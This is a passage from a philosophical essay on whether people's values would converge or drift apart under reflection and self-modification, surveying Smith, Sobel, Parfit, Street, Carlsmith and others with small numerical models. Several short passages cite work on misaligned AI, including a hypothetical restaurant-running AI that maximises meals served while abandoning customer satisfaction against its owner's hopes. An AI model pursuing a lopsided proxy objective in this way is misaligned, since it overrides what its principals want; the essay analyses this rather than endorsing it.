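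Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all built their systems around the same familiar judgments, for example that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Few people would have adopted a system that got those judgments wrong, so their agreement about charity is poor evidence that they would agree about what to do with a galaxy. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

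Alexander admits that his scatter plot understates the problem. The man with the strongest arm still has an excellent grip, but a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination by religious standards, not the second-best outcome. He uses a map of the trains around San Francisco instead. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

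Differences don't always grow at the extremes. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* points out that shares in different industries move mostly independently in ordinary times but crash together. Moral views may also converge on the worst outcomes. Joan, Mina and nearly every religion would agree that a galaxy full of torture is bad, probably more firmly than they agree on ordinary questions such as income tax. They disagree mainly about which outcomes would be best.

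Alexander finds the same split in himself. His intuitions favor following all the lines at once, so beyond West Oakland every destination is far from something he cares about. He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe morality depends on our conception of it. With self-modification, he could resolve the conflict by deleting his attachment to one of the lines. But two people with exactly the same mixed feelings might delete different attachments.

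### Pleasure and meaning

A small invented example shows what the separation depends on. Two people, A and B, each have 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure, p, and meaning, m. They judge a life as follows:

- A's score is p + 0.9m.
- B's score is the square root of p × m.

A considers meaning a slightly inferior substitute for pleasure. B thinks a life needs both, and gives a score of zero to any life that lacks either.

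Suppose that at first, technology can't supply more than 5 units of either good. A and B both choose 5 units of each. A would prefer 5 of pleasure and 3 of meaning to 4 of each, and B wouldn't, but since they can both have 5 of each, this disagreement doesn't affect their choices until the technology improves.

| Most of either good that technology can supply | A's choice (pleasure / meaning) | B's score for A's choice |
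|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 6 / 4 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 7 / 3 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 8 / 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 9 / 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 / 0 | 0 |

The best score B could get is 5 at every stage. The first improvement lowers B's score by only 2% of that, and the last lowers it by 60%, so someone watching the early stages would see little cause for alarm.

A would hardly mind living in B's world, because A gives B's favourite life, 5 and 5, a score of 9.5 out of a possible 10. But B would find A's world worthless. A third person, C, scores a life as 0.9p + m, and so chooses 10 of meaning and no pleasure. A's world and C's have nothing in common, yet each gives the other's 9 out of 10. Two people can therefore want completely different outcomes without either thinking the other's is a disaster.

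A goes to the extreme because the tenth unit of pleasure is worth as much to A as the first. Suppose instead that A has diminishing returns, with a score of √p + 0.9√m. A still gives meaning nine tenths of the weight of pleasure, but now chooses about 5.5 units of pleasure and 4.5 of meaning, even with no limit on either good. B scores that split at 4.97, which is 99% of B's maximum.

How far people's choices diverge depends on the available options as well as on their values. In the example, gaining a unit of pleasure always means giving up one unit of meaning. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers happiness x and beauty y where 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20, so each further unit of either uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. If the value of a world is x + y, the best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who counted beauty at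 nine tenths of happiness would choose about 3.40 of happiness and 3.24 of beauty, and the total would fall by less than a tenth of one per cent. The choices stay close here because each further unit uses up more of the limit, even though nobody values further units any less.

They don't protect against leaving out a value altogether. Neth is mainly interested in cases where people pursue only what they can measure, as when a university department maximises its number of publications. Someone who pursued happiness and ignored beauty would choose 4.25 of happiness and 0 of beauty. If the world had started with 3 of each, the total would fall from 6 to 4.25, a clear loss. If it had started with 2 of each, the total would rise slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The same applies to a person who deletes her love of beauty, but not to one who only weakens it a little.

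### How small is a small difference?

A and B seemed to have similar values, but only because they gave similar scores to the choices they had at the time. Even then, A would have scored an outcome with 10 units of pleasure and no meaning at 10, and B would have scored it at 0.

If people nearly agreed about how good every possible world would be, more power would do little harm. Suppose Ruth and Owen score every possible world from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than 3 points. If Owen became all-powerful and created his favourite world, Ruth would score it at most 6 points below her own favourite.

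- Ruth scores Owen's favourite at most 3 points lower than he does.
- Owen scores it at least as high as he scores Ruth's favourite.
- Owen scores Ruth's favourite at most 3 points lower than she does.

So Ruth loses at most 6 points, however powerful Owen gets. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a summary of research on AI systems with almost the right values, mentions that a condition like this would rule out the worst cases. It also argues that guaranteeing the condition isn't feasible, because it would have to hold in every possible world, and a large disagreement could be confined to a handful of them.

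Agreement about most cases offers much less protection. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) concerns an AI whose values match human values in all but a certain share of cases, but the mathematics applies equally to two people. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes and Ruth considers none of them perfect. Owen could agree with her about 99 of them and still choose the one she likes least, if he considers that one perfect. Now suppose she considers 20 of them perfect and distinguishes between better and worse among the rest. To be sure of choosing her least favourite, Owen would have to disagree with her about at least 21 outcomes, since he would have to rate that one higher than she does and all 20 perfect ones lower. Guaranteeing a person's worst outcome therefore takes more disagreement when she considers more outcomes perfect.

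Cross and colleagues also consider agents that value all the same things but trade them off at different rates, as A and B do. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. The owner hopes for a compromise, but the AI might serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that for any efficient combination, however lopsided, some possible agent wants more of everything the owner wants and likes that combination best.

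The theorems show that broad agreement doesn't guarantee a tolerable result, but they don't show how often the result would be bad. Some of the values constructed in the proofs are very odd, with a sudden spike of approval for one terrible outcome, and real people may seldom have values like that. So the theorems don't establish that Ruth should expect a bad result.

### Ten metres or a hundred miles?

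In Forethought's essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that present agreement is weak evidence that people will agree in the future. Much of it, like the agreement about health, concerns only means. Two groups could share their top priorities, such as curing the easy diseases and ending extreme poverty, but have none in common further down their lists.

Some moral agreement also comes from conformity, since people with strange moral views find it harder to cooperate and trade. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the American government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. But the pressure seems to have changed what Mormons sincerely believe, not just what they say, so the example also suggests that conformity can lead to sincere agreement.

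Present disagreement isn't very good evidence of different values either. Two people may take opposite sides on euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalising it. If enough disputes are like that, people's values are already closer than they look.

The essay's most important reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so the similarity of their values now doesn't show how similar they would be after much more of it. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other whichever way they went, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Self-modification widens the range of places they could end up, since people could change the minds they reflect with. They might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

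Forethought models reflection as a random walk on a plane, where each point is a moral view. Suppose Ruth and Owen start at the same point, and each bout of reflection moves them one step in a random direction. Because the steps are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average squared distance from the start grows by one with each step. After 100 steps it is 100, so each of them is typically about 10 steps from where they began. The gap between them combines 200 independent steps, so it is typically √200, or about 14 (this is the root-mean-square gap; the ordinary average is about 12.5). Doubling the gap would take four times as many steps.

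Everything depends on how the steps are related.

| Steps | Typical gap after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 14 |
| Ruth's and Owen's steps have a correlation of 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Independent, but both go a tenth of the way back to the start before each step | 3.2 |
| Each picks a direction at random and keeps to it | 141 |

People who read the same books and argue with each other take correlated steps, so the gap between them grows more slowly, but it still grows. A steady pull toward one place would stop the growth. With the pull in the table, the gap would still be about 3.2 after a million steps. The pull could be a moral truth that people find persuasive, or some feature of human nature that they never edit. The random walk underestimates how far apart people like Steve could end up. Each pill he took against aggression made him want another, so his changes were more like steps in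 a single direction.

As an argument for divergence, the random walk comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the steps are independent and nothing pulls the walkers back, they will drift apart. The essay claims only that reflection is "at least partially" random, which is plausible but leaves open whether the gap between people's values would grow large or level off. The model is more useful for showing that an optimist has to find more than people influencing one another. Something has to keep pulling their values back, however far they have drifted.

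### Is everyone else a paperclipper?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, a powerful AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one wonderful experience, repeated endlessly. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the same worry applies to other people.

Slightly wrong values resemble the right ones across a limited range of options. A very powerful agent with slightly wrong values searches a far wider range, where the resemblance no longer holds. The world it likes best is therefore likely to be nearly worthless by the right values, as a universe of paperclips would be. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Other people's values differ at least slightly from yours, so if the reasoning is sound, you should expect to find their ideal universes nearly worthless too.

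In Carlsmith's examples, classical and negative utilitarians would diverge as Joan and Mina did, and classical utilitarians might diverge further over exactly which kind of pleasure to produce. Some of his friends are happy with experience machines or endless repetition, so by Yudkowsky's standards they would already throw away nearly everything of value.

The reasoning also applies to differences of any size. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might slightly change your values. If so, you couldn't trust even tomorrow's version of yourself to rule the universe, only yourself at this moment. Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it, and he thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must either weaken one of the assumptions or show that human values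 converge on reflection, which he says people have tended to assume without defending.

The assumption that small differences ruin value in general is too strong. A and C want opposite worlds, yet each still gives the other's 9 out of 10. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a special kind of small difference, in which a whole component of human values is missing. A face without a nose looks terrible, but faces with noses differ in countless ways, and most differences between people's values are probably more like those. Unfortunately, self-modification would make it easy to remove a whole component. Owen can't stop caring about truth now just by deciding to, but with good enough equipment he could do it in an afternoon.

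Carlsmith adds that much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with complete control. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because nobody could rearrange everything to suit themselves. If Owen can only rearrange his own house, Ruth can tolerate his having very different values from hers.

### Values that can be satisfied

Some values can be almost fully satisfied, and Forethought accepts that some people may have easygoing values of this kind. A woman might want good lives for herself, her family and her friends, and a future that isn't terrible for everybody else, and feel that anything beyond that hardly matters. She'd be content with almost anyone's ideal world as long as it allowed for these things, much as Ruth was safer when she considered 20 outcomes perfect.

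Most people want several things, and once some of their wants are satisfied, the others determine what they do next. Suppose Ruth and Owen each get 20√x in value from spending x on their own comfort, and y from spending y on a favourite project. Ruth's project is building cathedrals and Owen's is planting forests. For each of them, the hundredth unit spent on comfort is worth about as much as a unit spent on the project, and each later unit of comfort is worth less. With a budget of 100, they both spend everything on comfort and live alike. With a budget of a million, they each spend 100 on comfort and 999,900 on cathedrals or forests. Because their shared want for comfort is largely satisfied after the first 100, a difference that didn't show at the smaller budget determines nearly all their spending at the larger one.

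Forethought points out that selfish wants can be endless, just as altruistic ones can, though it thinks wealth might well make people more altruistic to some extent. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. The essay estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion between them and give away around $50 billion a year, some 6% of what they'd earn at a 5% return. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rich people soon run out of things to want for themselves, because some may intend to give later.

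Self-modification could also remove the limits on values such as compassion, which fades in most people after repeated appeals for money. Joan would see this fading as a defect and correct it, which would make her values much harder to satisfy.

### Wanting other people to get what they want

Suppose A also cares a little about B and adds a tenth of B's score to A's own. With no limit on either good, A now chooses about 8.5 of pleasure and 1.5 of meaning, and B's score rises from 0 to about 3.5 out of 5. By A's original standards, A's score falls by only 1.5%. This small concern for B has a large effect because A has no strong preference between the two goods. If A had cared only about pleasure, the same concern would have raised B's score to only 0.5.

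This kind of concern doesn't require people to want the same things. If Ruth wants Owen to get whatever he wants, what she wants for him changes as he does, and their other values can drift far apart without either wanting to ruin the other's life.

Forethought doubts that such concern for other people would last. After enough reflection, you and the people you now care about would all be extraordinarily different, and Forethought compares expecting to want the same things then to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever. This seems a better objection to shared tastes than to lasting goodwill, since plenty of adults wish their childhood friends well but have nothing in common with them. A more serious difficulty is deciding which version of a person to care about. When Steve comes to favour human extinction, a friend who wants him to get what he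 wants must either help him or go by what he wanted before he took the pills. People could also edit away their goodwill, as Ann did with nearly all her compassion.

### Similar brains and separate places

People have very similar brains, which is the most obvious reason to expect them to agree with each other more than with a machine. Carlsmith grants the similarity, but says nobody has shown that it's enough. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack, since even people who accept the same theory have many details left to settle. The comparison is fair if each person would accept only one outcome, but if each would be happy with any of a million, they are much more likely to find one that suits both. Similar brains also make the same argument more likely to move two people in the same direction,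 which keeps changes in their values correlated, but self-modification would change that similarity.

If people can't agree, they might live apart. Forethought imagines that people with fairly ordinary values make the Milky Way into their ideal home, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, take all the other galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. (Trade between groups might do better still, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.)

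This would suit people who care mainly about how their own lives go, but not Mina or groups who want every galaxy for themselves. Having similar values may even make compromise harder for such groups. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. They might each find it easier to compromise with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

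Living apart would probably make people's differences in values grow, even though it would make them easier to tolerate. Communities that no longer argue with each other, marry each other or read each other's books would change more independently. In the random-walk example, lowering the correlation between their steps from 0.9 to zero makes the gap after 100 steps about three times as wide.

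## Would fully informed and rational people want the same things?

In the random-walk model, the gap between Ruth and Owen stops growing only if something keeps pulling them back. Reason is an obvious candidate, because many moral disagreements come from false beliefs, bad inferences or too little time to think. If Ruth and Owen could get rid of all of these, perhaps they would want the same things. They could then edit themselves a good deal and still return to common values, as long as they were still able and willing to reason well.

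Even if full information led Ruth and Owen to the same moral beliefs, they might still have different motives, and their motives would guide how they modified themselves next.

### Better-informed judges

In a 1952 paper, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is roughly to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, has no stake in the matter and no passions about particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

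Two observers could know everything about a burglary, including what the thief and the victim felt, and still judge it differently because one feels more pity and the other more anger. Firth could say that only one of them is "normal", as his definition of an ideal observer requires, but if most people modified their temperaments, the other might become the normal one.

Firth idealises an impartial judge, whereas Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), idealises a person's own desires. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. Suppose Owen wants to be famous because his parents noticed him only when he won things. If he often pictures how little the admiration of strangers would make up for that, the wish may fade. If the wish survives, Brandt would call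 it rational. He excludes rewards, appeals to prestige and artificially induced feelings from the therapy, so a pill that abolished the wish wouldn't show that it had been irrational. But the therapy starts from whatever desires a person already has, so two people could come out of it wanting very different things.

Peter Railton, in papers from 1986, treats the idealised person as an adviser to the actual one. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. For morality, Railton asks what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He accepts that a person could know the answer and not be moved by it. If he is right, full information might give Ruth and Owen the same moral beliefs, but it wouldn't guarantee the same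 motives.

(All these theories assume that there is one fully informed version of each person, which some philosophers doubt.)

### Loving Leningrad

Michael Smith made a bolder case in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: that moral judgements are beliefs about objective matters, that people who make them normally have some motive to act on them, and that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. His solution goes roughly as follows.

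1. What a person has reason to do is what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances.
2. Her fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, reasons correctly, and has desires that form a coherent and unified whole.
3. When people argue about reasons, they are arguing about what anyone in those circumstances has reason to do. "Reason" doesn't mean one thing when Ruth says it and another when Owen does.
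4. So there are reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
5. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, so they probably would.

If this works, it gives people shared motives as well as shared beliefs. Someone who believes her fully rational self would want her to save a drowning stranger, but who has no desire to do it, is incoherent by her own standards. She can fix this only by changing the belief or acquiring the desire.

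Smith's ideal self gives advice, as Railton's does. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) describes a man who wants only pleasure. Over time he'd get more pleasure from an apple than from the chocolate in front of him, but he can resist the chocolate only by doing something painful. His ideal self has no trouble with temptation and would just eat the apple. It would advise the man to do the same, unless the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure.

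In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith offered an explanation of why reasons should require agreement. The philosopher Philippa Foot had compared moral people to the citizens who defended Leningrad during the German siege. They fought because they loved their city, and it didn't trouble them that reason doesn't require anyone to love it. Foot saw nothing wrong with loving justice in the same way.

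Smith replied that a citizen of Leningrad can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, since each loves the place where he grew up. But we do disapprove of people who care nothing for justice, and we think they have made some kind of mistake. If there's no mistake, Smith thinks we can only dislike them, and dislikes are arbitrary. He dislikes people who constantly grin, and says he would readily get rid of this distaste if someone gave him a way to do it and a reason. He adds that we might then have to consider getting rid of our dislike of injustice too.

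Ruth has a method for changing her own values. If Smith is right, and she comes to think her love of justice is as arbitrary as a love of Leningrad, she loses a reason to keep it. But people keep many attachments they know to be accidents of their upbringing. The citizens of Leningrad starved for their city, and few of them would have taken a pill to love Berlin instead. Similarly, Gandhi can refuse a pill that would make him want to murder without proving that every rational being would agree with him.

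Smith's argument also depends on what people ordinarily mean when they talk about morality. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) reviews experiments that asked people whether at least one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. In a study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed the acceptability of early abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective only 15% of the time. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. So people ordinarily seem to assume a single right answer to some moral questions but not to others.

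### Beer, wine and cruelty

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) is the best-known attack on Smith's argument. It begins with the question of what it means for desires to converge. Smith means that rational people would have the same kind of desire, even if it is agent-relative. By that standard, people who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged perfectly, even if they often came into conflict.

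So even if Smith's argument succeeds completely, people might still want opposed outcomes. The problem also arises for people who aren't egoists, since a parent has special reasons to help her own child. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines the apparent tension between accepting such reasons, as Smith does, and requiring convergence.

People also differ in their tastes, and no amount of information will make everyone prefer beer to wine. In his book, Smith answers this by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. He likes beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to the wine bar. Rational people could therefore agree about what to do given each set of tastes.

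Sobel grants that this is a good answer for drinks. But he points out, following Allan Gibbard, that people don't treat all their preferences this way. Someone who hates spinach is happy to eat it if he comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. Gibbard calls preferences like the one against cruelty ideals. Some ideals are personal, as when a man wants to dress well even if he stopped caring about clothes, but doesn't think anyone else must. For desires to converge completely, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including the personal ones.

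The distinction between tastes and ideals matters a lot to people who can edit themselves. Owen and Ruth could be equally compassionate today and differ only in that Owen regards his compassion as a taste, while Ruth regards hers as an ideal. Owen can remove his compassion and then follow his remaining tastes, but Ruth will object in advance to becoming someone who doesn't mind lacking it.

Sobel also denies that reasons depend on agreement. Two people can argue about whether Ruth has reason to move to Spain, and one of them can be wrong, even if the answer depends entirely on what Ruth would want, because both are talking about Ruth. On the strictest reading of Smith, if rational people failed to converge, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. That conclusion is hard to take seriously, as Sobel says.

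Smith's evidence that moral argument produces agreement is weaker than it looks. Sobel notes that much past agreement came about through force, bad logic or religious authority, or among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good arguments. Smith also endorsed Derek Parfit's 1984 remark that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage, so we can't yet predict whether everyone will come to agree on it as they do on mathematics. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it also means we can learn little from the historical record about whether secular argument will produce agreement.

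Smith's view requires every possible rational being to agree. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident. As Sobel says, we can't make ourselves right by killing dissenters, and presumably we can't do it by editing them either. To keep human values from diverging, it would be enough for actual people to agree, which sounds much easier. But the more thoroughly people can edit themselves, the more of Smith's merely possible beings could come to exist.

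### Smith starts again

Thirty years after the book, Smith calls its argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider everything the other says and do their best to make their own views coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. One of them may have started from bad premises, but Smith can't say which without first knowing what is valuable, and he had hoped to find that out by seeing where ideal reasoners agree. In the book he blamed such disagreements on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he couldn't identify either without assuming what is valuable.

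He also gives up the demand that all desires converge. Fully rational people can want to live in very different ways, and he no longer thinks this is a problem.

Smith's new argument starts from the idea of an agent, something that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Agents can be better or worse examples of their kind, just as a parasite is a good one if it gets plenty of nourishment at its host's expense. A good agent reliably does what it has reason to do, and would do so in other circumstances too. Smith thinks coherent desires alone don't make an agent reliable enough, because its later desires may clash with its earlier ones and other agents may get in its way. Agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and wanted not to interfere when others used them. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these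 two desires, and may otherwise want anything.

Ben, the egoist, would object that his success depends on other people not interfering with him, but that if he is strong enough, he can succeed even if he interferes with them. Smith replies that strength is a fragile basis for success, since Ben could easily have been weaker. That's true of the egoists we know, but it would be less true of one who had spent a century making his position secure.

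If the argument works, it supports only two shared motives. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, describes the result as two principles to be weighed against each other, one like a rule against interfering and one more like a duty to bring about good results. He admits that the weights are vague. Suppose Owen is drinking himself to death and Ruth could lock up his wine. This would help him keep his abilities but interfere with how he uses them. Two ideal agents who weigh the principles differently could disagree about whether she should do it, and Smith thinks people will largely have to settle such matters by agreeing on social rules.

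### Why be an agent?

Smith's new argument is a form of constitutivism, the attempt to derive norms from what it is to act. The most ambitious version is Christine Korsgaard's claim that people who act for reasons are committed to valuing the capacity to do so, in themselves and everyone else.

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch objects that even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves, we still need a reason to be agents. He imagines someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without the aims or commitments that agency requires. The shmagent "shmacts" rather than acts, but he can still do ordinary things such as getting dinner. Telling him the definition of an agent isn't enough to show that he is making a mistake.

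Defenders of constitutivism answer that nobody can ask whether to be an agent without already being one, because only agents ask for reasons. Enoch thinks that being unable to escape agency doesn't show that we have a reason to pursue its aims, just as being unable to stop playing chess wouldn't show that you had a reason to win.

The dispute makes little practical difference to people who can't change their own natures, but Ruth could act on it. While she is still an agent by anyone's definition, she could consider an edit that kept her intelligence and ability to plan but removed whatever commits her to valuing other people's agency. If Korsgaard is right, the edit would end Ruth's life as an agent and leave something else in her place. That might well put Ruth off, but it would do so because she already cares about being an agent. Someone who didn't care could go ahead without making any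 error of reasoning that Korsgaard's argument has yet identified.

Such an edit may also be impossible, because perhaps any creature that can plan and reflect has to value agency in others, just as any triangle has to have three angles. That would make shared motives very likely. But intelligent criminals plan and reflect all the time, and Kantians usually say that these criminals are committed to valuing others' agency but fail to live up to it. If a person can fail that badly for a lifetime, having the commitment does little to keep people's motives similar.

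### Who are "we"?

David Lewis, who wrote another of the 1989 symposium papers, held in *Dispositional theories of value* that our values are whatever we would tend to value in ideal conditions. He didn't think value depended on every rational being's agreement. For Lewis, valuing something is wanting to want it, and the ideal conditions mainly involve imagining it as fully as possible. Ruth doesn't value jealousy, because she'd rather not have it. She might come to value solitude if she could properly imagine what it's like.

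The answer then depends on who "we" are. If all human beings have the same dispositions, "we" can include everybody and there are human values. If people differ, something can be a value for one population and not for another. Lewis hoped for wide agreement, but his theory, unlike Smith's, doesn't fail without it. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) treats it as a recurring problem for dispositional theories when people don't converge, because it's then unclear whether a thing is really a value.

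Lewis's theory fits self-modification well. Ruth and Owen begin in the same population. After a few hundred edits, each might belong to a population of one. They would then mean different things by "value", and neither would have made a mistake.

Ruth could instead insist that "value" means what she and Owen were disposed to value before the edits, so cruelty wouldn't become good just because they changed. But the edited Owen could define the word by his own dispositions in the same way, and by his definition the old Ruth would be wrong. Smith makes a similar point about someone who dislikes every version of himself that doesn't care about justice, since those versions also dislike him. Ruth's definition may settle what she can truly say about Owen, but it won't change what he wants.

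### Agony on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a mild pain on any other day. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows he will be the one in agony. Parfit thought the man was obviously irrational.

Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against moral realism came up earlier, disagreed in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She discusses what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people with strange values whose desires and beliefs fit together perfectly. One is Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. Street thinks a person's reasons follow from his own values once he has made them coherent, so this Caligula, who has overlooked no fact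 and made no error of logic, has no reason to stop. She thinks this conclusion is easier to accept once we imagine in detail how unlike us such a creature would have to be.

Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains how Street fills in the details. If the man's indifference vanishes at midnight, he wakes on Tuesday in agony and in conflict with his earlier self, who arranged it, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. So Street prefers to imagine a man who stays indifferent on Tuesdays as well. He feels the pain calmly, rather like a monk walking on hot coals, and he no longer seems crazy.

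Chappell thinks this changes the subject, because a man who feels pain that calmly may not really be suffering. He proposes a test in which the man chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would cause the Tuesday suffering and also make him believe it's Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. If he picks Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

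The test shows that much of Street's case depends on making the man's pain less bad, but it doesn't show what mistake he makes if he picks Tuesday. His preferences are consistent, and he knows what the agony will be like. Anyone who still calls him irrational has to say that some facts, such as what agony is like, give him reasons whether or not he responds to them.

Natural selection has presumably ensured that we don't meet people like this, but self-modification could produce them for ordinary reasons. Suppose Owen needs a painful medical treatment every Tuesday for a year and spends the rest of each week dreading it. An edit that stopped him caring about future Tuesdays would spare him the dread. It would also make him agree to a much more painful treatment on a Tuesday to avoid a headache on a Wednesday. If he still minded the pain once Tuesday came, he would then regret having agreed.

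### Parfit's hope

Parfit replies to Street in *On What Matters* (2011) that reasons come from facts about the things we want and don't depend on our wanting them. Agony is awful, so everybody has a reason to avoid it, whatever day it falls on. On this view, Caligula's only mistake is failing to respond to the reasons he has.

Parfit thought a great deal depended on this. He argued that nothing matters if there are no objective truths about reasons, according to the summary of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to him edited by Peter Singer.

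On Parfit's view, then, an idealised person is more like someone who accurately detects reasons than someone who creates them. An online discussion of Sobel's work, *Against utilitarianism*, contrasts theories on which our idealised responses track independent facts about reasons with theories on which they constitute those facts. If the responses track such facts, that would explain why people agree, just as two good thermometers in one room agree. If they constitute the facts, nothing outside Ruth and Owen explains why their responses should match.

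Parfit's convergence claim is that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He said that if this were false, we should doubt our ability to recognise truths about what matters. As part of his case, he argued that the defenders of three rival theories are climbing the same mountain on different sides, because the best versions of those theories support the same principles. One theory comes from Kant, one is based on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and one is based on the rules with the best results.

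Parfit's argument is impressive, and it's some evidence that disagreements between theories are shallower than they look. But he revised each of the theories before they agreed, and many of their defenders were not persuaded. His clause about distorting influences also faces the problem that Shinger and Shcanlon pose for Smith. His claim is trivial if he can call a belief distorted because it is false, and if he has to identify distortions independently, nobody knows whether the remaining beliefs would converge.

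Smith himself compared questions about what to want with subjects in which thinking alone can find the truth, such as logic and mathematics. According to another blog post, *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), he suggested that truths in these subjects are just whatever we would all come to believe if our beliefs were as informed and coherent as possible. We would then have as much reason to expect agreement about what to want as about what to believe. But mathematicians who have never met regularly prove the same theorem, and nothing comparable has happened with desires.

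In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell asks when actual disagreement matters more than the mere possibility of other coherent views. Parfit already knew that a Caligula was possible, so it's hard to see why creating a real one by editing should change his mind. Similarly, nobody would revise arithmetic because a pill made people believe that seven and five are thirteen.

Human values could therefore diverge even if Parfit is entirely right about reasons. His claim is about what people would believe under good conditions, and he insisted that having a reason is different from having a motive. People could accept everything in *On What Matters* and not be motivated by it, or could modify themselves so that they no longer met the conditions. At best, he gives grounds for expecting that people who remain willing and able to look for the truth would share beliefs.

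### Can everyone see that pleasure is good?

A few philosophers think they know where reflection would lead if it went well. Neil Sinhababu argues that it leads to hedonism. He thinks you can tell that pleasure is good by attending to it, just as you can tell that lemon yellow is a bright colour by attending to your experience of it. He argues that other moral beliefs come from methods that must often go wrong, because the people who use them disagree so much. If we keep only the beliefs that a reliable method supports, we keep the belief that pleasure is good and little else.

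Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reach a similar position in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They think a moral intuition deserves trust only if it seems self-evident after careful thought, other careful thinkers share it, and we can't explain it well by something unrelated to its truth. Our special concern for our own children fails the last test, because evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was justified. They think natural selection wouldn't have favoured concern for distant strangers, so the principle that everyone's good is equally important passes.

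This is the most specific prediction of convergence. If it's right, Ruth and Owen would gradually discard their attachments to honesty, loyalty and other values as products of evolution or upbringing. Both would arrive at something like Joan's view that only pleasure matters, no matter whose it is.

But introspection may be less reliable than Sinhababu needs. If people can confuse wanting with liking, as some of the patients with electrodes may have done, they can probably also confuse liking something with seeing that it is good. People can notice by introspection that a bath feels nice, but they need more than introspection to conclude that the feeling makes the world better, and that it would make the world just as much better if a stranger had it.

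Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad, at least as well as it explains why we love our children. Creatures that didn't mind burns would have died young. Hedonists reply that they are directly aware of how bad pain is, so they aren't relying on an inherited opinion. A devoted mother might say the same about how much her daughter matters. The hedonist has the better case, since we are more directly aware of our own experiences than of a daughter's importance, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

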